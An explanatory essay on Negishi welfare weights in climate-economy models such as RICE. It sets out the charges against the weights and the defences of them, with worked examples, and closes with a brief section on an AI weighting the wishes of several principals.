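| How damage falls | Poorer person loses | Richer person loses |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | $200 (5%) | $2,000 (5%) |
| Equally on everyone | $1,100 (27.5%) | $1,100 (2.75%) |
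| In inverse proportion to income | $2,000 (50%) | $200 (0.5%) |

If climate damage is proportional to income, the best carbon price is very close to the price in a model without inequality within regions. It is much higher if everyone loses the same amount, and higher still if the poor lose the most. In that last case, the poorest fifth of Africans would see no lasting growth in consumption even under the policy that looks best in that simpler model.

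If every income group had its own Negishi weight, the planner would judge the three rows of the table almost equally bad as long as the damage was small, because the total loss is $2,200 in each. The distribution of damage can affect the carbon price in NICE only because the planner values a dollar more when it belongs to a poor person than to a rich one.

Dennig and colleagues also asked whether taxes could offset the effect of inequality on the carbon price. They added a flat consumption tax to the model and shared the revenue equally within each region. If everyone loses the same amount from climate change, the tax rate would have to be 65 percent to bring the carbon price down to what it would be without inequality inside regions. Even this figure assumes that the tax would not discourage anyone from working.

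Evidence on how climate damage is distributed between rich and poor people is limited. Dennig and colleagues conclude that poor people probably lose a larger share of their income, and cite an estimate for tropical storms in which a 1 percent higher income is associated with 0.4 percent more damage. By that estimate, the poorer person in the example would lose about $630, or 16 percent of their income, which is well above 5 percent but far below the 50 percent in the extreme case.

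### The weights compared with the discount rate

Economists have argued far more about how to weight future people than about how to weight poor people. Lang repeats the three runs with a pure time preference of 0.1 percent a year, the rate used in the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British government.

| Pure time preference of 0.1% | Negishi weights | Equal weights, uniform price | Equal weights, regional prices |
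|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price in 2025 | about $100 | $121 | from $23 in Africa to a full phase-out in the richest regions |
| Peak warming since 1900 | 1.84°C | 1.73°C | 1.59°C |
| Total industrial emissions (billion tons) | 1,373 | 1,199 | 1,005 |

With Negishi weights, lowering the discount rate quadruples the carbon price, cuts emissions by 64 percent and lowers peak warming by 1.16°C. At the higher discount rate, replacing the Negishi weights lowers peak warming by 0.07°C with a uniform carbon price and by 0.40°C with regional prices. In RICE, the discount rate therefore affects total warming much more than the weights do. The weights mainly affect who pays, since they determine whether an American company faces a carbon price of $25 or $338.

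Changing the weights also has a larger proportional effect when the discount rate is low. At the low rate, equal weights reduce emissions by 13 percent with a uniform price and by 27 percent with regional prices, compared with 5 and 21 percent at the higher rate. A planner with a lower discount rate gives more weight to the damage in Africa because most of it is far in the future.

Inequality within regions could make the weights as important as discounting. Dennig and colleagues find that if damage is inversely proportional to income, the best carbon price under Nordhaus's assumptions of 1.5 percent and an η of 2 is similar to the price in RICE under the Stern Review's assumptions of 0.1 percent and an η of 1. That is the extreme case in the table of losses, so it shows only how large the effect could become.

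Lang lists inequality within RICE's regions as a limitation of the study and proposes repeating it with finer models such as NICE. In the two-region theory, greater inequality widens the gap between the two uniform carbon prices but doesn't change which is higher. More detailed regions could therefore make the effect of equal weights much larger without making its direction any more certain. To be more certain of the direction, modellers would need better evidence on climate damage and the cost of emissions cuts in each region. Lang also uses a single model that leaves out uncertainty about the climate and the economy, and other models could give different results.

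The Negishi run also has the time-preference distortion that Anthoff and colleagues found in RICE's weights. The planner discounts African damage using the world's average income growth in the Negishi run, but using Africa's own faster growth in the runs with equal weights. The difference between $25 and $29 therefore reflects changes in both the weights between regions and the discounting within them. A run with fixed Negishi weights would help separate the two effects.

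## The dispute over using the weights

Stanton makes three charges against climate models with Negishi weights. The models give more weight to the welfare of people in rich regions than to that of people in poor ones. They account for a dollar mattering less to richer people when comparing the present with the future, but not when comparing America with Africa. And the people who use the results are rarely told either of these things.

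### Three charges

The first charge follows from the size of the weights. In RICE, an American's utility in 2025 has roughly 70 times the weight of an African's, so the planner would accept a large loss of utility in Africa to avoid a small one in the United States. RICE gives everyone the same utility function, so it can make a dollar count the same everywhere only by giving an American's utility this extra weight. A modeller therefore can't answer the charge by saying that the weights only equalize dollars and don't rank Americans above Africans.

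A sceptic who denies that we can compare people's utility could escape the charge, but climate modellers cannot, because they add up utilities to measure welfare. Stanton points out that the economists who first combined summable utility with diminishing marginal utility accepted the implication that redistribution to poorer people raises total welfare. She cites Paul Samuelson's remark that Marshall, Edgeworth and others of their time thought dollars spent in the market would deserve equal weight only after a redistribution of wealth. Robbins avoided this conclusion by refusing to add up utilities, whereas climate modellers avoid it by using the weights.

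Two regions that do not lend to each other illustrate the second charge. In the first period, people in the rich region consume $40,000 each. Fifty years later, people in the poor region consume $16,000 each. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar adds 2.5 times as much welfare for the later, poorer people, but RICE's formula values their dollar at 43 cents. The formula accounts for how much richer they are than their own grandparents, but not for how much poorer they are than the people who could pay for emission cuts today.

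One reasonable reply is that a model meant to copy a market should include diminishing marginal utility in comparisons over time, because it affects how much people save, but not in comparisons between regions, because no market moves money to the poor on the grounds that they need it more. This works for one person planning a lifetime, but Stanton objects that observing how people trade off their own present and future is quite different from using those choices to weigh one generation against another. RICE runs for almost six centuries, so most of its tradeoffs are between people whose lives don't overlap.

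The same inconsistency is common in research on the social cost of carbon, the monetary damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) examines a database of 515 studies with original estimates. It finds that economists routinely cite diminishing marginal utility as a reason to discount the future, yet often ignore it when comparing countries. Fewer than 5 percent of the papers from 2020 to 2025 give extra weight to the losses of poor regions.

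On the third charge, modellers usually write that the weights equalize the "shadow price of capital" across regions. Stanton shows that in a standard model this has the same effect as equalizing the weighted marginal utility of income, but few readers without training in economics would guess it. She thinks it extremely likely that many, if not most, of the officials, campaigners and citizens who rely on the results do not know what the weights do. She has no survey of users to support this, but the model descriptions she quotes are hard to follow. Some modellers, including Nordhaus and Yang in 1996 and Manne in 1999, described the weights more plainly.

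*Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* repeats the complaint in 2026, citing Stanton as well as Abbott and Fenichel's 2014 manuscript *Following the Golden Rule: Negishi Welfare Weights Without Apology*. Someone can want modellers to explain the weights without wanting them to abandon the weights.

### Four remedies

Stanton proposes four remedies and would welcome any of them, alone or together:

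1. Keep the weights, but explain clearly what they do to the results.
2. Drop the weights and let the model redistribute income, ideally publishing runs with and without them side by side.
3. Maximize money instead of utility.
4. Use models that do not maximize welfare at all.

The third remedy, counting a dollar the same however rich its owner is, would greatly lower the discount rate. Suppose that pure time preference is 1.5 percent a year, η is 1.5 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year. A planner who maximizes utility then discounts future dollars at 4.5 percent, so $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $1.20 today. Under the third remedy, the discount rate falls to 1.5 percent and the same damage is worth about $23. This treats time and place consistently and would justify much deeper emission cuts. But it doesn't address the first charge, because a dollar lost in Malawi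 still counts the same as a dollar lost in Switzerland. Stanton suggests adding a weight for poor regions that policymakers could raise or lower.

Her example of the fourth remedy is PAGE, the model behind the Stern Review. PAGE has logarithmic utility but does not equalize incomes, because it only simulates the policies that a user enters. This avoids the problem for the modeller, but the user still has to decide whether a policy that helps India and hurts Canada is better than one that does the reverse.

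The list leaves out the option of equal weights without redistribution. Stanton treats dropping the Negishi weights and allowing transfers as a single step, but a modeller can drop the weights and still forbid transfers.

### A simulation of the market

Nordhaus has defended the weights by arguing that the maximization need not express a view about welfare. Lang quotes his 2013 explanation that one can interpret optimization either as a way to simulate competitive markets or as a way to compare how policies affect welfare. Nordhaus adds that if the distribution of endowments is unacceptable, the maximization is "purely algorithmic" and has "no compelling normative properties". In the DICE manual, he and Sztorc likewise reject the picture of a central planner running the world.

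Negishi's theorem supports this reading, but it is less clear which market RICE simulates. In actual markets, most emitters do not pay for the damage they cause around the world, so the outcome is inefficient. The Negishi solution describes an imaginary market in which every emitter pays for the total damage in dollars and no region compensates another. A modeller who computes it has already put an ambitious climate policy into the market. The result is still useful as the answer to a conditional question: how far would emissions have to fall for the outcome to be efficient if no money changed hands between regions? (Strictly speaking, RICE's time-varying weights do not answer even this question exactly, because they distort time preferences.)

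A purely algorithmic result becomes contentious when people take it as policy advice. RICE-2010 has a scenario called "optimal", in which climate policies maximize economic welfare, and people outside economics could reasonably read that as a recommendation. *Optimal Climate Policy with Negative Emissions* describes DICE as widely used to advise policymakers on the optimal strategy for ending carbon emissions. DICE needs no Negishi weights, but a minister who takes its optimum as advice is unlikely to treat the regional version, RICE, differently. Zito Guerriero and colleagues observe that economists often present the social cost of carbon as largely value-neutral, although any choice of an "optimal" path means weighing winners against losers.

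Lang notes, following Kelleher, that "positive" results, which describe a market, are sometimes presented as statements about how governments should design policy. Using them that way requires a separate ethical argument for the weights.

Economists have had the same argument about discounting. Nordhaus took the discount rate from market returns, which show what the money could earn elsewhere, while Stern derived it from ethical principles. Critics of the market approach answered that choosing to follow the market is itself a value judgement. Following the market also has odd consequences. According to Zito Guerriero and colleagues, estimates of the social cost of carbon based on market rates rose as interest rates fell, although we did not owe future generations any more than before. Negishi weights would shift similarly. If the price of oil doubled, people in oil-exporting countries would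 become richer and their weights would rise.

### Transfers that will not happen

A second defence is that rich countries will never agree to equalize incomes, so a model whose solution requires it is useless. Stanton disputes the premise because rich countries already redistribute income on a modest scale through grants, cheap loans and debt relief. She adds that climate modellers don't usually limit themselves to what is practical today, since they often recommend emission cuts that are impossible with current technology.

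Yet Stanton partly accepts this defence when she writes that Negishi weights lead to policies that would be optimal in a world where redistribution cannot and will not take place. Brad DeLong replied in a 2016 notice for Equitable Growth that this is not quite right, because even if nobody can redistribute anything, a good policy is one that does the most good when everyone's utility counts equally.

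A small example shows why. A government can afford one flood wall, and two districts with equal populations need it.

| | Rich district | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | $40,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss per person without a wall | $300 | $200 |
| Loss as a share of income | 0.75% | 5% |

Suppose the government cannot move money between the districts. A planner with Negishi weights protects the rich district because it would lose more dollars, while a planner with equal weights and logarithmic utility protects the poor one. Both planners face the same constraint on transfers, so the constraint cannot explain why they choose differently.

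If transfers were possible, the government could build the wall in the rich district and have each resident there pay $250 to a resident of the poor district. Everybody would then be $50 better off than if the wall were built in the poor district, so even the planner with equal weights would prefer to protect the rich one. The Negishi planner's choice of location therefore makes the most sense when compensation is available. But the defence relies on compensation being unavailable, and in that case it matters more which district gets the wall.

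The choice of weights also affects whether a uniform carbon price is best. Lang builds on two papers from the early 1990s, by Chichilnisky and Heal and by Eyckmans, Proost and Schokkaert, which show that a uniform price is best only if countries can make unlimited lump-sum transfers or the planner has chosen weights that exclude distributional concerns.

Lang therefore recommends two separate steps. The modeller first chooses the welfare weights on ethical grounds and then lists the things that governments cannot do. For a planner with equal weights, each restriction changes the best policy:

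| What governments can do | Best policy with equal weights |
|---|---|
| Make any transfers they like | A uniform carbon price, and transfers that equalize consumption |
| Set different carbon prices, but make no transfers | High prices in rich regions and low prices in poor ones |
| Set only a uniform carbon price, and make no transfers | A price whose level takes account of who gains and who pays |

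The Negishi solution also has a uniform price and no transfers, so the planner in the last row could have chosen it, but generally finds something better. Time-varying Negishi weights build both restrictions into the weights, so a reader cannot relax one to see its effect. Lang doubts that a uniform price is realistic, because carbon prices differ widely between countries. A complete ban on transfers isn't quite realistic either, given aid and climate finance, and Lang suggests that modellers try a range of plausible limits.

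Defenders of the weights can fairly ask why a country that refuses to make large transfers would accept a carbon price of $338 a ton while Africa pays $5. It might not, but a modeller can add that refusal as another restriction, for example by requiring that no region lose more than 1 percent of its consumption in any decade. Anyone can then see the limit and argue that it is too generous. A modeller who uses a weight ratio of 70 to 1 may arrive at an equally modest policy, but presents a guess about what rich countries will tolerate as a judgement about how much Africans matter.

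Negishi weights still have a practical advantage. Money can move between regions in a large model by many routes, such as Yang and Nordhaus's technology transfers. A modeller who bans transfers has to find and block each one, whereas Negishi weights leave the planner no reason to use any of them. Lang acknowledges that real political limits are hard to turn into equations, particularly in such simple models. This makes the weights convenient for modellers, but it may not persuade people in poorer countries to accept them.

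### Efficiency first, redistribution later

Economists have long hoped to treat poverty and climate change as separate problems. If lump-sum transfers can address poverty, as in the second welfare theorem, climate policy can aim at efficiency alone.

Lang answers with Leslie Shiell's (2003) argument that the efficient amount of emission cuts depends on who holds the wealth. The amount people would pay for a safer climate varies with their income, so redistributing wealth changes the total they would pay.

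Suppose a little more warming would hurt Ana as much as losing 1 percent of her consumption, and would hurt Ben as much as losing 3 percent of his, because he farms on low ground. With logarithmic utility, these percentages stay the same however much they consume.

| | Ana would pay | Ben would pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has $80 and Ben has $20 | $0.80 | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| Each has $50 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $2.00 |

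If preventing the warming costs $1.70, doing so is inefficient before the redistribution but necessary for efficiency afterwards. A government that set its climate policy before redistributing would therefore build too few wind farms.

Redistribution doesn't always raise the efficient level of emission cuts. If warming hurt Ana and Ben equally, by 1 percent each, the total would be $1 in both rows. If η were also above 1, willingness to pay would rise faster than income, and the total would be lower after the redistribution. Except in special cases, redistribution changes the efficient level of cuts, so the Negishi solution identifies an efficient level only if the transfers never happen, which leaves the poverty unaddressed. Lang quotes Amartya Sen's 1985 warning that the theorem has little practical relevance where no political mechanism would redistribute ownership, or where people are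 reluctant to use one.

Emission permits offer a more practical version of the defence. Governments could give poor countries a generous share of the permits, and trade would then ensure that the cheapest emission cuts happen first. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, accepts that fairness and efficiency can be handled separately if permit markets are competitive, transparent and cheap to use. It adds that real markets fall short of these conditions and that the allocation of permits affects how those markets work, so governments face a tradeoff between fairness and efficiency.

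### Rewarding what people bring

None of these defences includes the claim that Negishi weights are fair. Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2016) come closer to that claim. They set out three axioms that determine how much a bundle of goods contributes to any measure of welfare. They then look for weights under which what people get is proportional to what they bring, in the sense that the social value of a person's endowment, divided by the value to that person of what they consume, is the same for everyone. The weights with this property coincide with Negishi weights.

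In the two-person market, Ana brings $80 of the $100 worth of goods and consumes $80 worth. If we think people should get out what they put in, her weight of 0.8 is a fair reward.

How convincing this argument is depends on what counts as putting something in. Ana's goods contribute 80 dollars, and she gets credit for them whether she made, inherited or stole them. If she and Ben swapped endowments, they would also swap most of their moral claims, although neither had done anything. The principle is more appealing when applied to bread that its owner baked than to oil that happens to lie under its owner's land.

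Climate change adds a further difficulty because it isn't obvious who owns the atmosphere. *Coase Meets Negishi* (Lang, Kotchen and Gordon, 2026) connects the choice of weights to this question. Its title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, known for arguing that polluters and their victims can reach an efficient outcome by bargaining once it is clear who has which rights.

Imagine a steel mill that emits 20 tons of smoke, each of which does $10 of harm to a fishing village. The mill can avoid 10 of the tons for $5 each, but the rest would cost $20 each to avoid. Efficiency requires the mill to avoid the first 10 tons and emit the others. That costs $50 for the cuts and leaves $100 of harm, and there are several ways to divide the bill:

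| Who has the right | The mill bears | The village bears |
|---|---|---|
| The mill may pollute, so the village pays for the cuts | $0 | $150 |
| Each side bears the costs that fall on it | $50 | $100 |
| The village has a right to clean air, so the mill pays for everything | $150 | $0 |

The smoke and the initial wealth of the mill and the village are the same in all three cases, but each row has its own welfare weights. Lang and colleagues call the weights for a right to pollute "beneficiary pays" and those for a right to no pollution "polluter pays". Negishi weights correspond to the middle row, a mixture of the two kinds of right in which no money changes hands. The other rows require international payments, which resemble the climate finance and the compensation for "loss and damage" that poor countries ask for in negotiations.

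This gives Negishi weights their own rationale, as the weights for one particular division of rights. It also weakens the claim that using them merely means accepting the world as it is. Someone could accept the existing distribution of wealth and still think the mill should pay the village, which would require different weights.

### Official practice

When governments do adjust for income, they give more weight to the poor. Their distributional weights are money weights, which ordinary cost-benefit analysis sets to one for everybody.

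*Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for departing from this. The first is that a dollar adds more to total welfare when it goes to a poor person, which requires only equal welfare weights. The second is that society may care about how evenly welfare itself is spread, which calls for higher welfare weights on people who are worse off, the opposite of what Negishi weights do. The paper also mentions a 2008 proposal by Graham that needs no weights. Under this rule, governments should not adopt a life-saving regulation if it leaves the poor as a group worse off, however much everyone else gains.

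In Britain, the 2022 edition of the Treasury's Green Book, the guide to appraising public spending, bases distributional weights on an η of 1.3. A pound then counts about 2.5 times as much for someone with half the median income as for someone at the median, and about 0.4 times as much for someone with twice the median. In the United States, the White House budget office revised Circular A-4, its guide to analysing regulations, in November 2023 to allow federal agencies to use similar weights with an η of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which tells agencies to describe distributional effects separately.

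Regulators can also avoid relying on unequal willingness to pay by giving every life the same monetary value. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* explains that if analysts valued risks at what each group would pay to avoid them, they would recommend putting hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods, even if residents got no compensation. A single average value prevents this, but it has no basis in the theory. Where buyers pay for a safety feature themselves, a standard based on the average can also force poor people to spend more on safety than they want to.

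These rules compare people within one country, whereas climate damage crosses borders. Germany's environment agency has recommended figures for the cost of carbon that give greater weight to damage in poorer countries. Zito Guerriero and colleagues give the formula for such an equity-weighted cost. Leaving out time and risk, it is

$$\text{SCC}_{*} = \sum_i \left(\frac{c_*}{c_i}\right)^{\eta}\Delta_i,$$

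where $\Delta_i$ is the damage to person $i$ in dollars, $c_i$ is that person's consumption, and $c_*$ is the consumption of a reference person whose dollars serve as the unit.

The choice of reference person greatly affects the figure. In the earlier example of a rich and a poor region that each suffer $15 of damage from a ton, the cost is $30 without equity weights. With logarithmic utility, it is $75 in the rich region's dollars and $18.75 in the poor region's. These match the carbon prices that a planner with equal weights set in each region. Both figures represent the same loss of welfare, just as 5 miles and 8 kilometres are the same distance. A rich country can use the $75 to judge any emission cut that its own taxpayers fund, at home or abroad. If it applied that figure to cuts that people in the poor region pay for themselves, it would ask them to spend up to four times as much as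 a planner with equal weights would.

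## When there is no single market outcome to copy

An instruction to copy the market makes sense only if there is exactly one outcome to copy. Sometimes there are several, or none until a court or government decides who owns what. If nobody sells insurance, the market may produce an outcome that no planner would choose. People with nothing to sell have no influence on the outcome.

### Who owns the air

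In the example of the steel mill and the fishing village, the mill avoids 10 of its 20 tons of smoke at a cost of $50, and the other 10 tons do $100 of harm. Suppose the mill's owners have $450 and the villagers $300 before anyone bears these costs. With logarithmic utility, the welfare weights are proportional to what each side has left.

| Who has the right | Mill has left | Village has left | Weights, mill : village |
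|---|---|---|---|
| The mill may pollute, so the village pays for the cuts | $450 | $150 | 3 : 1 |
| Each side bears the costs that fall on it (Negishi weights) | $400 | $200 | 2 : 1 |
| The village has a right to clean air, so the mill pays for everything | $300 | $300 | 1 : 1 |

Lang and colleagues use this kind of result to challenge a common argument for Negishi weights, that they keep climate change separate from global wealth inequality. Wanting to separate the two does not single out one efficient outcome, because climate change and climate policy have distributional effects of their own. The mill's starting $450 and the village's starting $300 do not determine who bears the $150.

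In the middle row, the mill may emit exactly 10 tons for free and must avoid the other 10 at its own expense. This is an odd kind of right, because a government would have to work out the efficient amount of smoke before writing it into law. The row can still look like the natural default because *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* describes the Negishi solution as the only efficient outcome without transfers.

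Coase wrote in the 1960 article quoted by Schlag (2013) that "there can be no market transactions" until the law settles who is liable for the damage. He added that if trading costs nothing, the final result maximizes the value of production whoever is liable. The example is consistent with this, since the mill avoids the same 10 tons in every row. The law changes only who pays, and this changes the weights.

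Even a clear right may not determine the weights. If the mill has the right to pollute, it will accept anything above $5 to cut a ton that is cheap to avoid, and the village will pay up to $10. At $5 the weights are 3:1, as in the table. At $10 the mill ends up with $500 and the village with $100, so the weights are 5:1. If the village has the right instead, the mill will pay between $10 and $20 a ton to emit the 10 tons that are expensive to avoid, and the weights can range from 1:1 to 1:2. A tougher negotiator therefore gets a larger weight. The beneficiary-pays and polluter-pays weights avoid this problem because they come from liability rules, which in the example make one side pay exactly the other's costs.

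The amount of smoke can also depend on who has the right, if villagers would pay more for clean air when they are richer. Suppose the village has only $100, and each ton is as bad for the villagers as losing 4 percent of what they have. If the mill may pollute, they would offer $4 to avoid the first ton. The mill wants at least $5 to avoid a ton, so it emits all 20. If the villagers own the air, the mill has to buy permission, and with many mills and villages the price settles at $6.67 a ton. The mill buys permission for 10 tons and avoids the other 10, which costs it only $5 a ton. The mill's payments leave the villagers with $167, and 4 percent of that is $6.67. Both outcomes are efficient, but there is twice as much smoke when the mill has the right.

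A market for smoke needs more prices when the smoke harms many people. Hammond describes an imaginary economy in which people trade rights to pollute along with ordinary goods. Each household has its own price for smoke, equal to the harm that one more ton does to it, and the polluter pays the sum. If the village has 100 households and a ton does 10 cents of harm to each, the mill pays $10 for that ton. Hammond notes a serious problem, which David Starrett found in 1972. Harm to others breaks the convexity that the second welfare theorem needs. Once smoke has driven the fishers out of the bay, more smoke does them no further harm, so splitting the bay between steel and fish may be worse than using it all for either one. The efficient frontier can then curve inward, and no weights would lead a planner to the efficient outcomes on that part of it.

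### Three equilibria from the same endowments

Even when everybody knows who owns what, supply can equal demand at more than one set of prices. Shapley and Shubik (1977), in *An Example of a Trading Economy With Three Competitive Equilibria*, worked one out in numbers. The example here is of a type common in textbooks. Ana owns all 45 units of x, and Ben owns all 45 units of y. Their utilities are

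$$u_A = -\tfrac12\log\!\left(\frac{343}{x_A^2}+\frac{8}{y_A^2}\right),\qquad u_B = -\tfrac12\log\!\left(\frac{8}{x_B^2}+\frac{343}{y_B^2}\right).$$

Each of them cares more about the good they own but needs some of the other, and neither is very willing to replace one good with the other. If y costs one dollar, the markets clear at three different prices of x:

| Price of x | Ana's x and y | Ben's x and y | Value of Ana's endowment | Value of Ben's endowment | Negishi weights, Ana : Ben |
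|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 42 and 24 | 3 and 21 | $360 | $45 | 8 : 1 |
| $1 | 35 and 10 | 10 and 35 | $45 | $45 | 1 : 1 |
| $0.125 | 21 and 3 | 24 and 42 | $5.63 | $45 | 1 : 8 |

When x costs $8, Ana is rich and keeps nearly all of her x. The price stays high because so little x is for sale, and Ben has to give up more than half of his y to get 3 units of x. When x costs 12.5 cents, their positions are reversed. All three outcomes are efficient.

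In the earlier market, the search for the weights reached 0.8 and 0.2 from any starting guess, but here the result depends on the guess. A program that starts with equal weights stops at once, because both budgets already balance. If it starts with slightly more weight on Ana and sets each new weight to her share of the total wealth, it moves slowly to a ratio of 8 to 1 in her favor. If it starts with slightly more weight on Ben, it ends at 1 to 8. A real market would also have trouble staying at the equilibrium with equal weights. If the price of x rises a little above one dollar, Ana's greater wealth raises the demand for x by more than the higher price reduces it, so the price keeps rising. Hammond warns more generally that the equilibrium a planner wants may be less stable than an undesirable one.

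*Computation and Multiplicity of Equilibria* (Kehoe 1991) attributes the problem to the fact that equilibria are usually fixed points, not solutions to a convex optimization problem. In this example, the planner's problem has one solution for any given weights, but finding weights that balance the budgets is a fixed-point problem with three solutions.

If Ana and Ben already trade at $8, an observer can calculate the weights from the prices they pay. But a planner who replaces the market before it opens knows only their tastes and endowments, which are consistent with Ana counting eight times as much as Ben or an eighth as much. This is awkward for the idea that Negishi weights reward people for what they bring, because Ana brings 45 units of x in every row while her weight changes.

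An economy has only one equilibrium if everyone has the same tastes and rich and poor people divide their budgets between goods in the same proportions. Multiple equilibria are harder to rule out when people differ in their tastes as well as in what they own.

### Insurance that nobody sells

Suppose one farmer has land on a hill and another in the valley. In a wet year the hill farm produces 90 sacks of grain and the valley farm, which floods, produces 10. In a dry year the yields are reversed. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and both farmers have logarithmic utility.

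If the farmers could insure each other, each would eat 50 sacks every year. Without insurance, each eats 90 in a good year and 10 in a bad one, which is only as good for them as 30 sacks every year. A planner with fixed weights would never choose this allocation. With logarithmic utility, fixed weights divide the grain in the same ratio every year, but the actual ratio is 9 to 1 in wet years and 1 to 9 in dry ones. To reproduce it, the planner would have to reset the weights whenever the weather changed, much as RICE resets its weights in every period.

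"Copy the market" could therefore mean two things here. A planner could reproduce what the farmers actually eat, or give them what they would eat if someone sold insurance. Negishi's formula with one weight per person gives the second outcome, which is better for both farmers but does not exist in any market. (Kübler could use fixed weights in a climate model with an inefficient market because the households in it could still trade consumption with one another in every period.)

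Missing markets for public goods cause a similar difficulty. Allouch and King (2021), in *Welfare targeting in networks*, study people who benefit from the public goods their neighbours provide. They show that either some redistribution of income would make everyone better off, or Negishi weights exist.

Anagnostopoulos, Carceles-Poveda and Tauman (2018), in *Value Preserving Welfare Weights for Social Optimization Problems*, extend their approach, which rewards people for what they bring, to economies like these. They set three conditions for measuring how much one more unit of a good contributes to welfare. Switching from kilograms to grams must not change the contribution of a given pile of apples. If two groups of goods affect welfare independently, a good's contribution must depend only on its own group. A tiny change in the goods or in the welfare measure must not make the contribution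 jump. The only measure of contribution that meets these conditions, apart from a choice of scale, is marginal welfare, which is how much welfare rises with one more unit of the good.

By this measure, each person's endowment contributes some amount to social welfare, and their consumption contributes some amount to their own weighted utility. Weights are "value preserving" if the ratio of the first amount to the second is the same for everyone. In the market where Ana has 80 percent of the wealth, a planner with equal weights gives her half the value of all goods, although her endowment contributes 78 percent of it, so her ratio is 1.56 and Ben's is 0.44. With the Negishi weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both ratios are 1.

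Negishi weights and value preserving weights always coincide when markets are complete and competitive. When markets are not, value preserving weights still exist in the cases that Anagnostopoulos and colleagues study, because they are defined using the planner's own shadow prices, not market prices. One could instead calculate Negishi weights for an imaginary economy without frictions and use them in the real one. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues object that a good's value in the real economy will usually differ from its price in the imaginary one.

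Their applications concern taxes. If the government can use lump-sum taxes, each person pays in proportion to the value of their endowment, so the distribution of wealth stays the same. In one of their models, the government can only tax income from labour and capital at flat rates. People differ only in how much capital they own, and everyone works the same hours whatever the tax, so a labour tax does no economic damage, while a capital tax discourages saving. But taxing only labour would take a larger share from people with little capital. A planner with value preserving weights therefore taxes capital as well, and taxes it more as inequality rises, but always less than labour. With equal weights, the capital tax exceeds the labour tax once inequality is large enough.

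According to Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, uninsured wage risk would strengthen the case for the labour tax. People whose wages turn out low pay less tax, so the tax partly replaces the missing insurance. They distinguish this from redistribution, which they define as a transfer between people whose prospects differed before anyone knew who would be lucky. The two farmers have the same prospects, so a planner who moves 40 sacks from one to the other every year is insuring them, not redistributing.

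Earlier research on saving, which used equal weights, found that economies with missing insurance markets usually have too little capital. It is unclear whether more capital would be better because it insures people or because it redistributes to the poor. Value preserving weights could help separate the two effects because they do not count redistribution as a gain in itself, but Anagnostopoulos and colleagues leave this for later work.

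Value preserving weights can also lead a planner to redistribute money where the market is working well. Compare an engineer who can earn $20 an hour and has no savings with a clerk who can earn $10 an hour and has $160. Each has 16 hours a day and works 8 of them. If they worked every hour, each would have $320. Yet without taxes the engineer's ratio is 1.5 and the clerk's is 1.25, so the planner would move money to the engineer. This happens because the formula counts the engineer's time as one contribution and skill as another. If we leave skill off the list of contributions, both ratios are 1 and the planner does not redistribute.

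In a version of this model with roughly American levels of inequality, the richer type gets about 13 times the weight of the poorer type. Taxes and payments then reduce the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality, by 4.2 percent, whereas equal weights would reduce it by 54 percent and the actual American tax system reduces it by about 23 percent. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues see it as an advantage that their weights, like real governments, redistribute a little. But the example of the engineer and the clerk suggests that the direction of this redistribution depends heavily on which personal qualities the modeller counts as endowments.

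They do not claim that the weights are fair. In their view, the weights could be called fair if people deserved all the differences in what they start with, but equal weights are easier to justify if those differences are due to luck.

### People with nothing to trade

Negishi could give everyone a positive weight because he assumed that everyone starts with a positive endowment.

Suppose Cara joins Ana, who has $80, and Ben, who has $20. Cara owns nothing and is too ill to work. With logarithmic utility, the weights are 0.8 for Ana, 0.2 for Ben and zero for Cara. A first dollar would do Cara more good than any number of extra dollars would do Ana, but because a Negishi weight is the inverse of marginal utility, Cara's extreme need reduces her weight to zero.

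Later proofs relaxed some of the early conditions on endowments. *The Classical Theorem on Existence of Competitive Equilibrium* (McKenzie, 1981) presents a version without the survival assumption, which requires that everyone be able to survive on what they own without trading. This extends the theorem to a tailor who would starve without customers. But Cara, unlike the tailor, has no skill that customers will pay for, so she has no money to spend even if an equilibrium exists.

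A government could give Cara an endowment. Suppose it creates emission permits worth $30 and hands them out, and assume for simplicity that this adds $30 to total wealth. If each person gets a third, Ana has $90, Ben $30 and Cara $10, so Cara's weight rises from zero to about 0.08. If Ana gets all the permits because she has always been the polluter, Cara's weight stays at zero. A planner who then copies the market outcome also adopts the government's decision about who gets the permits.

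People not yet born are in a similar position in today's markets. Suppose parents own 90 barrels of oil, which they can burn now or leave to a child. If they care only about themselves, they burn all 90, and a planner who copies this outcome gives the child a weight of zero. If the law reserves 30 barrels for the child, the planner gives the child half the parents' weight.

Most parents care about their children, so the child would usually get something even without an endowment. If the parents value the logarithm of the child's consumption half as much as that of their own, they keep 60 barrels and leave 30. The child's own weight is still zero, and the child gets the 30 barrels only because the parents want to leave them. A planner who wanted the child to have 45 barrels would have to give the child a separate weight equal to half the parents' weight. The zero weight matters most for slow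 damage such as climate change, because few people care about strangers three centuries from now as much as they care about their own children.

The unborn will one day own their labour, which could be counted as an endowment. If all generations could trade in one market, people born in 2150 could promise some of their future work in return for cleaner air, and they would have positive weights. This market is as imaginary as the farmers' insurance, because nobody can sign a contract before they are born. Climate models such as RICE avoid the problem by treating each region as a single family that lives forever and owns everything its descendants will ever produce. People born in 2150 then count in the planner's sum, with a weight that depends on the region they are born in.

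## An AI that serves many people with Negishi weights

When an AI acts on behalf of several people or groups, called its principals, their wishes will sometimes conflict. A designer could give each principal a Negishi weight so that the AI treats them as a market would. No one seems to have published a proposal to do this, though a few papers come close.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) come closest to this idea in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They describe an ideal market as a form of alignment because it leads to the outcome that maximizes everyone's values "weighted by their initial endowments of goods", and they note that someone who starts with little has a low weight. They don't mention Negishi, and they attribute the weights to the Pareto criterion. That is not quite right, since the criterion accepts any efficient outcome and only the endowments narrow the choice.

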